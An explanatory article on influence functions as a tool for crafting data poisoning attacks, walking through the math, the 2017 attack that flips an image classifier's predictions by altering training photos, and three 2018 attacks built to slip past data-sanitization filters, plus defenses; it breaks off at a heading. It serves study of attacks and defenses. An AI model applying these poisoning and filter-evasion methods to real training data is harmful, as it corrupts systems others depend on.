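# Influence functions as a tool for crafting data poisoning attacks

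## What data poisoning and influence functions are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that a machine learning model trained on them misbehaves. Many systems learn from material that outsiders supply, such as product reviews, emails or malware samples, and an attacker may need only a user account to contribute. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006.

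An influence function, an older tool from statistics, gives a first-order estimate of how a trained model would change if one training point had a different weight or value. The estimate can be of the change in the model's parameters or in its loss on some example (a measure of how badly the model fits that example). Statisticians use these estimates to find which observations a result depends on. An attacker can use them to decide which training point to change, and in which direction, without retraining the model for every candidate. A defender can use them to trace an error back to the data that caused it.

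Poisoning attacks differ in their aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the error rate across ordinary inputs and can make the model useless. A targeted attack causes errors on inputs the attacker has chosen, for example by making a fake-news classifier accept every page from one website. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. According to NIST, indiscriminate attacks usually show up in a model's standard performance figures, while targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against.

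The literature on language models uses the term "data poisoning" in different ways. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for attacks that change just the training data, and uses "model poisoning" when the attacker also controls the training procedure. Influence functions are mainly relevant to data poisoning, where the victim trains the model and the attacker has to predict the result.

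### The attacker's problem

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the source of three attacks designed to pass data filters, describe poisoning as a game between two players. The attacker sees a clean training set D_c and adds a poisoned set D_p. The defender trains on the combination and obtains parameters θ̂. In symbols, the attacker's task is to

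maximize over D_p: L(θ̂; D_test)

where θ̂ = argmin over θ of L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p), and |D_p| = ε|D_c|.

Here ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. At ε = 3%, an attacker facing 1,000 clean points may add 30. The attack is indiscriminate if the test set D_test holds ordinary inputs and targeted if it holds a few chosen ones. The attacker wants to increase the number of wrong answers, but that number changes in jumps, so Koh and colleagues substitute a continuous loss that an optimizer can increase.

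Crafting a data poisoning attack is a bilevel problem, an optimization whose objective depends on the solution to another optimization. The attacker controls only the data, which affect the test loss only through training, so evaluating a candidate poison exactly requires training a model. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so practical attacks rely on approximations or special structure in the learner.

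The formulation assumes that the attacker knows the training algorithm, the clean data and the test set. Researchers usually defend this assumption by arguing that a system's security should not depend on secrecy, and that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details or collect similar data. Error rates measured this way are therefore close to a worst case, and a less informed attacker would probably do less damage.

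### Data sanitization

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that if a defender trains on all the data without filtering it, even one poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. The common defense is data sanitization, which means removing anomalous-looking points before training. Defenders reason that poisoned points closely resembling clean ones cannot change the model much, so an effective attacker has to use unusual points.

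The defender scores every point by how odd it looks and discards those whose score exceeds a threshold. Koh and colleagues set the threshold to discard 5% of each class. The points that a given rule would let through form its feasible set. An attacker who knows the rule adds to the bilevel problem the constraint that every poisoned point must lie inside that set.

Their experiments use five detectors, which differ only in the score:

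- L2 is the distance from the point to the centroid, or average, of its class.
- Slab is the distance from the class centroid measured only along the line that joins the two centroids, with all other directions ignored.
- Loss is the point's training loss under a model that the defender has first fitted to the whole unfiltered dataset.
- SVD, named after the singular value decomposition, is the distance from the point to a low-rank subspace, a flat region of few dimensions that captures most of the variation in the data.
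- k-NN is the distance to the point's k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5 in the experiments.

All five share a weakness, which is that the defender computes the centroids, the subspace and the neighbours from data that already include the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues measured how much this can matter on MNIST-1-7, a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. With a filter built on the true class centroids, they could certify that test error would stay below about 7% even with 30% poisoned data. An attack with the same share of poison raised the error to 40% when the filter used centroids estimated from the contaminated data. With 5% poison or less, the task remained resilient even with estimated centroids. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) avoids the weakness by assuming that the defender builds the L2 and slab filters from a clean initial dataset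 that the attacker cannot touch, though few defenders who collect data from the public can be sure of having one.

### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this statistical tool to modern machine learning and used it, among other things, to flip an image classifier's predictions by altering training photographs of dogs and fish. The paper starts from a classic result, which it credits to *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982). The result follows from the fact that a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum.

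Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training points, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize it, so that ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Now give one training point z a small extra weight w. The new minimizer θ̂_w satisfies

∇R(θ̂_w) + w∇L(z, θ̂_w) = 0.

Write Δ for the shift θ̂_w − θ̂ and expand both terms around the old parameters:

∇R(θ̂) + w∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + w∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The first term is zero. The product of w∇²L and Δ is negligible, since Δ is itself about as small as w. What remains is HΔ ≈ −w∇L(z, θ̂), and dividing by w and letting it shrink to zero gives the influence of upweighting z on the parameters:

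dθ̂_w/dw = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The derivation requires a training loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), so that H has an inverse. Logistic regression with a regularization penalty meets this requirement, but deep neural networks generally do not.

Removing z amounts to setting w = −1/n, so the same expression also estimates the effect of deletion. Altering an input takes one step more. To replace x by x + δ, take weight 1/n away from the old point and put it on the new one. The shift in the parameters is then roughly −(1/n)H⁻¹ times the difference between the two points' gradients, and for a small δ that difference is about ∇ₓ∇L(z)δ. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss gives the quantity an attacker wants, the change in test loss per unit of change in the training input:

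−(1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z).

Reading from the right, ∇ₓ∇L(z) describes how the training point's loss gradient changes as its input changes. H⁻¹ converts that change into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang interpret H⁻¹ as the resistance of the other training points. In directions where those points vary little, the loss is nearly flat, so a small change in the gradient moves the parameters a long way. ∇L(z_test) picks out the part of that movement that raises the loss on the test point. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters against the gradient, and the 1/n because the altered point is one of n training points.

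Some statements of the formula, including Koh and Liang's definition, omit the 1/n, although Koh and Liang restore it when they turn to computation. Leaving it out doesn't change the direction of the attack, but it makes the predicted effect n times too large.

The upweighting formula also helps explain which training points are dangerous. In logistic regression, ∇L(z) is scaled by the probability the model gives to the wrong label for z, so points the model fits badly, such as outliers and mislabelled examples, tend to have more influence.

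### A worked example

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 with loss ½(θ − x)² for each value x. Training returns the mean, θ = 3. On a test value of 4, the loss is ½(3 − 4)² = 0.5.

Suppose the attacker can alter the 6. The gradient of the test loss is 3 − 4 = −1. The Hessian is 1, and the mixed derivative ∇ₓ∇L is −1. With n = 4 the formula gives −(1/4)(−1)(1)(−1) = −0.25, so each unit taken off the 6 should add a quarter to the test loss. Moving 6 to 5 should raise it from 0.5 to 0.75. Retraining gives a mean of 2.75 and a loss of 0.781, which is close. (Without the 1/n, the prediction would have been 1.5.)

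If the 6 moves to −94, the formula predicts a test loss of 0.5 + 25 = 25.5. Retraining gives a mean of −22 and a test loss of 338, about thirteen times as much. The estimated shift in θ is exact in both cases, because a mean is a linear function of the data. The whole error comes from treating the test loss as a straight line when it is a parabola. In more complicated models, the curvature H also changes as θ changes, which is why attackers who use the formula move a point a little, retrain, and recompute the influence.

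The large move also shows why a defender has to filter. Without a filter, the attacker could go beyond −94, and a more extreme value would do more harm. But such a value is easy to catch. Even measured from the corrupted mean of −22, the point at −94 is 72 units away, while the other three points are 23 to 25 units away. An L2 filter with any threshold between 25 and 72 therefore removes it and brings the test loss down to 2. The small move from 6 to 5 brings the point closer to the mean, so a filter based on distance is less likely to remove it than before.

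### Forerunners

The statistical side of this began with honest data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked how far a fitted regression would move if the analyst deleted one observation. His measure, now known as Cook's distance, is

D = (t²/p) · v/(1 − v),

where p is the number of parameters, t is the observation's residual divided by its standard error, and v, its leverage, measures how unusual its inputs are. A point can thus be influential because it fits badly, because it sits in an unusual place, or through some mixture of the two. In a set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year with the largest t was 1956, but 1951 had the greatest influence, with a D of 0.61 against 0.23. An analyst who looked only for large residuals would have picked the wrong year, and a data filter that looks only at training loss can go wrong in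 the same way. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, extended the approach to groups of observations.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this kind of calculation in an attack. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with a wide margin, and its solution depends only on the training points at or inside that margin. The attack copies a training point and flips the copy's label. It then moves the copy step by step in the direction that most increases the loss on a separate validation set, and updates the SVM after each step. Biggio and colleagues found this direction by differentiating the SVM's optimality conditions, assuming that a small step leaves the same points on the margin.

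The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits, with training sets of 100 images. In the runs shown, adding one poisoned image, about 1% of the training data, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the flipped label alone did. Results varied considerably between runs because the training sets were so small. For a linear SVM, the validation loss can rise without limit as the poisoned point moves outward, so the attack has to stop once the point is too far from the training data.

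Mei and Zhu put such attacks into the general bilevel form, with an added penalty for the amount of tampering. The choice of penalty affects which data the attack changes. One of their examples uses a century of records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year. A line fitted to these records falls by 0.1 days a year. The best attack for hiding this warming trend changes every year's figure slightly if the penalty is on squared changes, but changes only the last figure, by a large amount, if the penalty is on absolute changes. Mei and Zhu suggested a defense based on this, which is to work out what the best attack would change and have analysts inspect those items first.

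The earlier attacks replaced the inner training problem with its optimality conditions and differentiated those. For logistic regression, the matrix to invert is the Hessian, and its inverse multiplies the same mixed derivative ∇ₓ∇L as in the influence formula. These attacks sum the training losses instead of averaging them, which puts the factor 1/n inside the Hessian. Koh and Liang therefore call their attack mathematically equivalent to the earlier ones for continuous data. They add that influence functions could also handle discrete changes, such as swapping a word or a label, because weight can move gradually from one point to another even when no intermediate point exists. They did not test such an attack.

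## 2017: altering training images to flip a prediction

Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines worked only when the poisoned digits looked obviously altered. Koh and Liang made a highly accurate neural network misclassify a chosen test photograph by altering a training photograph in ways no one could see. As far as they knew, no one had done this to such a network before.

### The attack step by step

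The attacker chooses a test image to flip and a real training image to alter, then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the influence gradient, which estimates for every pixel of the training image how the test loss would change if that pixel changed.
2. Move each pixel by a fixed step (0.02 in the experiments), up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
3. Project the result back onto the set of images that have the same 8-bit representation as the original.
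4. Retrain the model on the altered data.

Koh and Liang ran this loop 100 times for each test image. Step 2 uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel separately. To a first approximation, the test loss rises most when every pixel changes by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Researchers were already using the same rule to build adversarial examples, which are test images altered to fool a trained model.

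The limit in step 3 is very tight. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the network computes with decimals. The altered values must round to the same whole numbers as the originals, so the two images look identical on a screen. Taken literally, this means that saving the poisoned image as an ordinary file would erase the changes. However, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes Koh and Liang's limit as two levels out of 255, and a change of that size could survive saving.

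### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

The influence gradient contains the product H⁻¹∇L(z_test). For a model with p parameters and n training points, forming and inverting the Hessian H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. A logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries. For a deep network with millions of parameters, the calculation is infeasible.

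The attacker needs only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector. For any vector v, Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, so for a single training point, software can compute this Hessian-vector product in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without writing out H. Koh and Liang used two methods to compute the product with H⁻¹ from products with H.

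The first, conjugate gradients, finds H⁻¹v by minimizing ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, whose gradient, Ht − v, is zero exactly when t = H⁻¹v. This requires only products of the form Ht. An exact answer takes p steps, though a good approximation takes fewer. Each step passes through all n training points, which is slow on large datasets.

The second method uses the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …,

which converges once the loss is scaled so that no eigenvalue of H exceeds 1. (If H is the single number 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2.) The calculation starts from u₀ = v and repeats

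u_j = v + (I − H_j)u_{j−1},

where H_j is the Hessian of the loss at one randomly drawn training point. Each step therefore touches one point instead of n, and averaging several runs reduces the noise. On the MNIST model, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates, which is fewer draws than the 55,000 training points. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential points. The quality of this step matters when judging the whole approach, since a poor approximation can make influence functions look less reliable than they are, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out.

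Once the attacker has H⁻¹∇L(z_test), the same vector serves for every training image, so comparing many candidates for alteration adds little cost.

### Results on dogs and fish

Koh and Liang attacked a classifier built on Inception v3, an image-recognition network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They froze every layer except the top one and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. The classifier got 591 of 600 test photographs right, and they tried to flip each of those 591 predictions separately. Altering one training image flipped 335 of them (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

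One image is only about 0.06% of the training set, and ten are about 0.6%. Each attack targeted one test image and used its own altered training set. The 57% figure is therefore the share of test images that an attacker could have flipped by targeting each one separately, not the error rate of a single poisoned model.

Another test targeted 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once, in various poses and settings, by raising the average loss over all of them. Altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of the 30. A copy of the code for this test, notebook.community's *fig5 attack multiple*, lists 2,048 trained parameters and 100% test accuracy before the attack.

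Koh and Liang measured how far the attack moved the altered images, relative to the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In pixels, the images moved by less than 1% of that average distance. In the network's final feature layer, whose outputs the top layer uses to classify, they moved by about as much as the average distance. A filter that compares pixels would therefore find almost nothing, while one that compares features might catch the attack. Koh and Liang raised feature-based detection only as a possibility. A shift of that size would not necessarily put an image beyond a filter's threshold, because clean images also vary in how far they lie from the centre.

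They also found that the attack changes the training image in directions where the other training images vary little, so the model overfits in those directions and misclassifies the test image. They expected attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

Ambiguous or mislabelled images are good ones to alter because they already have a lot of influence. The image that flipped the 16 dog photographs contained both a dog and a fish. The model's confidence in that image's label was 77%, the lowest in the training set. The next lowest was 90%.

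### Why training only the top layer is an easy case

With the other layers frozen, training only fits a logistic regression on 2,048 fixed features, although the attacker must still differentiate through the whole network to compute the pixel gradient. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is strictly convex, as the influence formula requires. Retraining is also quick enough to repeat 100 times per target.

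Having more weights than training images also helps the attacker. With 2,048 weights and 1,800 images, there are at least 248 independent directions in which the training features do not vary, and in those directions only the penalty limits changes to the weights. Shafahi and colleagues similarly note that with more weights than examples and no duplicate images, the top layer can fit every training point, including a poisoned one.

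*Poison Frogs* (2018) attacked the same network on the same task without using influence functions. Its method alters an image from one class until its features nearly match those of a target from the other class, while its pixels stay close to the original. The altered image is then added to the training set with its correct label. One added image flipped the target's prediction in all 1,099 trials, and overall test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was still 100% when each pixel's change was limited to two levels out of 255. These results aren't perfectly comparable with the 57%, since the attack added an image instead of altering one and used a different test set. *MetaPoison* (2020) also reports 100% success on dogs and fish with one poisoned dog, over ten targets and with a smaller network. Because several methods reach 100% on this task, their results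 on it are weak evidence of how well any of them would work elsewhere.

Retraining every layer makes the attack much harder. When only the top layer is retrained, a poisoned image rotates the decision boundary, by 23 degrees on average in Shafahi and colleagues' trials. In a smaller network that they retrained in full, the boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poisoned image's features moved away from the target's and back among those of its own class. A single poisoned image failed, and reaching a success rate of about 60% took 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in.

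Koh and Liang tested the accuracy of influence estimates on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, but they did not attack a fully trained network. The small network's Hessian was not positive definite, so they had to add a constant to its diagonal. For the 100 most influential training points, the predicted effects of removal had a correlation of 0.86 with the effects of retraining. That is encouraging, but the network is tiny, and removing one point is a much smaller change than an optimized attack. Tests on larger, fully trained networks came later, including one in 2026 that used influence functions to craft the poison.

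### Measuring vulnerability

Koh and Liang suggested that developers could use the size of the influence gradient to measure how vulnerable a model is. They did not test whether this measure predicts which attacks succeed. Because the gradient is computed for the model trained on unaltered images, it may miss damage that builds up over many rounds of altering images and retraining.

Later work supports the idea that some inputs are much easier to attack than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored each test image by how often clean models classified it correctly throughout 100 training runs. They then ran gradient matching, an attack on fully trained networks, with 1% of the training images poisoned. On aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against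 the 50 highest-scoring images and 94% against the 50 lowest-scoring. Part of the gap may come from images that clean models already got wrong.

The score did not work consistently on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Xu and colleagues attributed this to models that had not fitted the data well. They also proposed a measure that takes less computation and needs only a trained model: the smallest single gradient step on the parameters that would make the model give the attacker's chosen label. Both measures describe only the target, whereas the influence gradient also depends on the training image that the attacker would alter, which could make it more useful for deciding which training data to protect.

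### Tracing errors and finding flipped labels

Koh and Liang also tested how well influence functions trace an error to its cause, using hospital records for 20,000 diabetic patients. The data included 24 children under ten, and hospitals had readmitted three of them. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, picked at random, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training example. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have revealed the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

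A defender who has not yet seen an error can use self-influence, the estimated effect of a training point on the model's loss at that same point. It approximates how much worse the model would fit the point if the point were missing from the training data. Mislabelled points tend to score high because the model has to bend to fit them, while other data already support the clean points, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. For logistic regression, the size of the self-influence is

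q² · xᵀH⁻¹x,

where q is the probability that the model gives to the label opposite the recorded one. Like Cook's distance, it multiplies a measure of poor fit by a measure of how unusual the input is. Training loss depends on q alone, so it can miss an odd, mislabelled email that the model has largely managed to fit.

Koh and Liang tried this on Enron1, a collection of spam and legitimate email with 4,147 training messages. They flipped a random 10% of the labels, trained a logistic regression on word counts, and simulated a person checking messages in a given order and correcting any flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, repairing the data took fewer checks when messages were ranked by self-influence than when they were ranked by training loss or checked at random. None of the methods used the test data.

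Later comparisons broadly agree, at least for random flips. *f-INE* (2025) repeated the test on MNIST with 20% of labels flipped and found its own estimator only 3.8% better on average than influence functions. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, computed self-influence with TracIn, a method that adds up gradient products over the course of training. Self-influence was the best of the four signals they compared at finding uniformly random flips, but it was weaker when there were fewer flips and much weaker when all the flips were in one class. None of the signals could pick out corrupted images or images from another dataset.

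Those weak spots matter because an attacker would not flip labels at random. The dog and fish attack altered as few as one image in 1,800, while the spam test flipped one label in ten. The altered photographs also kept their correct labels. An ambiguous photograph might well rank near the top for inspection, but the person checking it would see an ordinary picture with nothing to correct. *Δ-Influence* (2024) describes finding even one responsible training example as difficult, if not impossible, in attacks of this kind, such as gradient matching. Myrtakis and colleagues excluded deliberate poisoning from their study.

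An attacker who knows that the defender ranks by self-influence can also craft poison that scores low. One way is to add several nearly identical points with the same wrong label. If the defender removes one, the model still learns the wrong label from the others, so each point has little effect on its own loss even though together they may do a lot of damage.

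## 2018: three attacks designed to pass data sanitization

Placing poisoned points close together helps them get past several detectors that defenders use to filter training data. Koh and colleagues used this to build three attacks, called influence, KKT and min-max. The attacks in these experiments are indiscriminate, unlike the image attack of 2017. Only the influence attack uses influence functions. On a spam filter, the other two did slightly more damage and took far less time.

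### The setting

The defender discards 5% of each class, then trains a linear support vector machine, whose hinge loss on an input x with label y (+1 or −1) is max(0, 1 − yθᵀx). The loss is zero when the model classifies the point correctly with enough margin, and grows linearly otherwise. The attacker knows the data and the training procedure. The poisoned fraction is at most 3%.

Koh and colleagues ran each of their five detectors separately on the same poisoned data and scored the attack by the smallest resulting increase in test error. An attack therefore succeeds only if it gets past the detector that works best against it.

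The experiments used two text datasets and two image datasets. Enron has 4,137 training emails, each described by 5,116 word counts, and IMDB has 25,000 reviews, each described by 89,527 word counts. Dogfish consists of neural network features of the dog and fish photographs used in 2017, and MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 handwritten digits.

### Getting past the detectors

A tight cluster of poisoned points can easily evade three of the detectors. It passes the k-NN detector however far it lies from the clean data, because its points are one another's nearest neighbours. It can also pull the SVD detector's low-rank subspace towards itself. Fitting many copies of one point lowers the training loss more than fitting a single outlier, so the copies also tend to pass the loss detector.

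The L2 and slab detectors depend on the class centroids, which barely move when 3% poison is added. To evade both detectors, the attacks use constrained optimization that keeps every poisoned point within the detectors' limits. The attacker can update the limits as the poison changes, or compute them once from the clean data.

Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison on a few distinct points need not weaken the attack. If some set of poisoned points makes a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression learn parameters θ̂, then an attack with no more points in total can do the same using only two distinct points, one per class. The number of copies of each point may be fractional. The theorem requires the feasible set of each class to be fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

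The proof is simple for the hinge loss. At θ̂ the gradients of the clean points, the poisoned points and the regularization penalty sum to zero, so the poisoned points matter only through the sum of their gradients. A point inside the margin has gradient −yx, and a point beyond it has gradient zero. The attacker can therefore drop the poisoned points beyond the margin and replace each remaining one with the average of those in its class. This average is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and the sum of the gradients does not change, so training still returns θ̂.

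The L2, slab, loss and SVD detectors all have convex feasible sets. The k-NN detector does not, but a cluster of poisoned points evades it anyway. In practice the feasible set changes because the defender fits the detector to data that include the poison, but this usually makes a cluster look more normal. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could then add a little noise to each copy.

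Attacks on text need an extra step because word counts are whole numbers. The attacks first find fractional counts and then round them at random, so that 0.3 becomes 1 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise. This preserves the average but moves points outward. A count of 0.3 adds 0.09 to a point's squared length before rounding and 0.3 on average afterwards. Over thousands of words, the difference can cause the L2 detector to flag the point. Koh and colleagues therefore limited the expected squared distance after rounding. They also repeated each rounded point two or three times to keep the poison concentrated.

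### The influence attack

The influence attack starts from clean points with flipped labels and moves them by gradient ascent on the test loss. The gradient comes from the same influence formula as in 2017, with the test loss averaged over the whole test set. After each step, the attacker projects each poisoned point to the nearest feasible point and retrains the model.

Koh and colleagues made this attack faster and stronger than earlier gradient attacks. At 3% poison on Enron, the attacker would otherwise have to move about 124 points separately, but the two-point theorem reduces this to two. The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, which makes the influence formula unreliable. They replaced the hinge loss with the smooth function δ log(1 + exp((1 − yθᵀx)/δ)), which approaches it as δ shrinks. Without these changes and the new rounding method,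 the attack could not raise test error on Enron above 10%.

### The KKT attack

The KKT attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimization problem. The attacker first chooses decoy parameters θ_d that have high test error, then looks for poisoned points that make training produce those parameters.

To find decoy parameters θ_d, Koh and colleagues added copies of selected test points with flipped labels to the clean data and trained on the mixture. The resulting model does badly on the test set but still fits the clean data fairly well. This fit is necessary because a small amount of poison cannot make training settle on parameters that fit the clean data very badly. The flipped points can greatly outnumber the poison the attacker is allowed to add, so they are used only to find θ_d. The researchers tried 48 candidates for θ_d on Enron and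 kept the one that led to the highest test error.

Training returns θ_d if the total gradient is zero there. With one distinct poisoned point per class, the condition is

g_c + ε₊∇ℓ(θ_d; x₊, +1) + ε₋∇ℓ(θ_d; x₋, −1) = 0.

Here ℓ is the loss on a single point, g_c is the average gradient on the clean data, including the regularization term, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the poisoned fractions in the two classes, which add up to ε. The attack minimizes the squared length of the left-hand side. For the hinge loss, that means minimizing

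‖g_c − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖²

over feasible points inside or on the margin. Once the attacker fixes the split between the classes, this is a convex problem that standard software can solve without using the Hessian. Koh and colleagues tried seven splits for each candidate. They also required the poisoned points to have low loss under θ_d, which helps them pass the loss detector.

The attack does not have to reach the decoy parameters exactly. Aiming for very harmful parameters and falling short sometimes did more damage than reaching milder ones.

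### The min-max attack

Steinhardt and colleagues introduced the original min-max attack in 2017. It avoids the bilevel problem by using training loss as a proxy for test loss:

L(θ; D_test) ≈ L(θ; D_c) ≤ L(θ; D_c) + εL(θ; D_p).

The approximation assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data, so the attack suits only indiscriminate poisoning. The inequality holds because losses are never negative. The attacker now maximizes the right-hand side, which is the same function that the defender minimizes (leaving out regularization).

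The algorithm repeatedly finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and that point. The points it finds become the poison.

This can fail when there is little poison, because the model may not fit the poisoned points. The training loss is then high only on those points, test error stays low, and the loss detector removes them. Koh and colleagues fixed this by also requiring the poisoned points to have low loss under the decoy parameters. Points that the current model fits badly and the decoy fits well tend to pull training towards the decoy. On Enron, the change raised the test error caused by the attack from 10.0% to 23.7%.

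The min-max attack also extends easily to more than two classes, because it chooses each poisoned point's label as part of the attack. On all ten MNIST digits, 3% poisoned data raised test error from 7.5% to 13.7%. The influence and KKT attacks would need to search over ways to split the poisoned points between classes, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows.

### Results

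The table compares the attacks on the Enron dataset at 3% poison. Without poison, test error is about 3%. For each attack, the attacker computed the detector limits once, from the clean data.

| Attack | Test error | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack was the slowest even though it was the only one running on a graphics processor. The 28 minutes for min-max covers only the first decoy, which already gave 23.0% error.

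Koh and colleagues also report higher numbers, 21% in their text and 23% in a figure caption, for a version of the influence attack that updates the detector limits after each round. They do not explain why the two numbers differ, although they note that random rounding makes results vary.

With 3% poison, the KKT attack raised test error on IMDB from 12% to 28%, and the min-max attack raised it to 29%. The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB. It raised test error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7.

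Control over the inputs seems to matter a lot. An attack that could only flip labels raised the error on the Enron dataset by about 2 percentage points, even though it had to pass only the L2 detector.

An attacker might do more damage than these figures show. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) computes a minimum number of poisoned points needed to produce a given model. On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, the KKT attack used far more than this minimum. The two-point theorem does not rule out stronger attacks, since it shows only that concentrating an existing attack does not weaken it.

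Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticized the earlier evaluations for generating some invalid poisoned points. They reran the three attacks and a fourth, and still found Enron highly vulnerable. With 3% poison, the best attack raised the error on Enron to 34.8% without a filter and to 28.8% with the L2 and slab detectors combined. The four attacks performed similarly on most datasets, so the results depended more on the dataset than on the attack.

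### Why MNIST-1-7 resists

A failed attack does not show that a dataset is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Steinhardt and colleagues addressed this with certificates, which are approximate upper bounds on the damage from any attack that stays within a given feasible set F. For any parameters θ, they compute

U(θ) = L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

The second term is calculated as if the attacker puts all the poison at the feasible point that θ fits worst. The defender picks the parameters with the lowest training loss, so their training loss cannot exceed U(θ) for any θ. The lowest value of U the algorithm finds is therefore an upper bound on the training loss. It is also an approximate upper bound on the test loss if clean training and test losses are similar and the filter does not remove clean points that matter much to the model.

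On MNIST-1-7 the two digits are far apart, and the L2 and slab limits leave little room for points that conflict with a good classifier. Even with centroids estimated from contaminated data, the worst training loss was 0.12 at up to 5% poison, and the 2018 attacks used at most 3%. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.12 allows an error rate of at most 12%. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because the 2017 paper illustrates its filters with thresholds that discard 30% of the data, whereas the 2018 defender discards only 5% and so leaves the attacker more room.

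Results with larger amounts of poison show why the bound is more informative than a failed attack. At 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, the influence attack raised test error by only 1.1 percentage points with fixed detector limits and 7.5 with updated ones. Steinhardt and colleagues had reached 40% error with a specialized attack that shifts the centroids on which the slab detector depends.

The certificates are much less reassuring for text. Even against filters that used the true centroids, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart.

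Suya and colleagues measured both properties along the direction that the clean classifier uses. The gap between the class averages was 6.25 times the spread within classes on MNIST-1-7, but only 1.18 times on Enron. As a share of the width of the feasible set, the gap was 0.23 on MNIST-1-7 and 0.01 on Enron. Without a filter, 3% poison raised the error by 2.4 points on MNIST-1-7 and by 31.9 on Enron. The link between these properties and vulnerability is a correlation across seven datasets, but it fits the theory. A low error rate on clean data does not mean a dataset is safe, since a version of Enron with the borderline emails removed had a clean error of 0.2% and was just as vulnerable.

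### When the attacker misjudges the defender

Koh and colleagues also tested the attacks on defenders whose regularization strength differed from the one the attacker assumed. They designed the attacks for a strength of 0.09 and varied the defender's from 0.009 to 0.9. The influence attack transferred worst. At 0.009, with the L2 detector in place, it produced less than 10% error, compared with 22% for min-max.

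In attacks against the L2 detector, test error generally rose as regularization increased, even though stronger regularization limits how far any one point can move the model. Koh and colleagues suggest that a more constrained model has more trouble fitting the clean and poisoned points together, so it fits the clean ones less well. The result also suggests that these attacks, unlike the 2017 image attack, do not depend on overfitting. But stronger regularization could also help the loss detector catch more of the poisoned points.

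In other tests, the defender used logistic loss instead of hinge loss, or stopped after one pass through the data. The attacks still worked against four of the detectors, but the loss detector greatly reduced the damage. Since only the best detector counts, this is a serious weakness of the attacks. An attacker who is unsure of the defender's model would have to choose poisoned points with lower loss and might do less harm.

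### Sever

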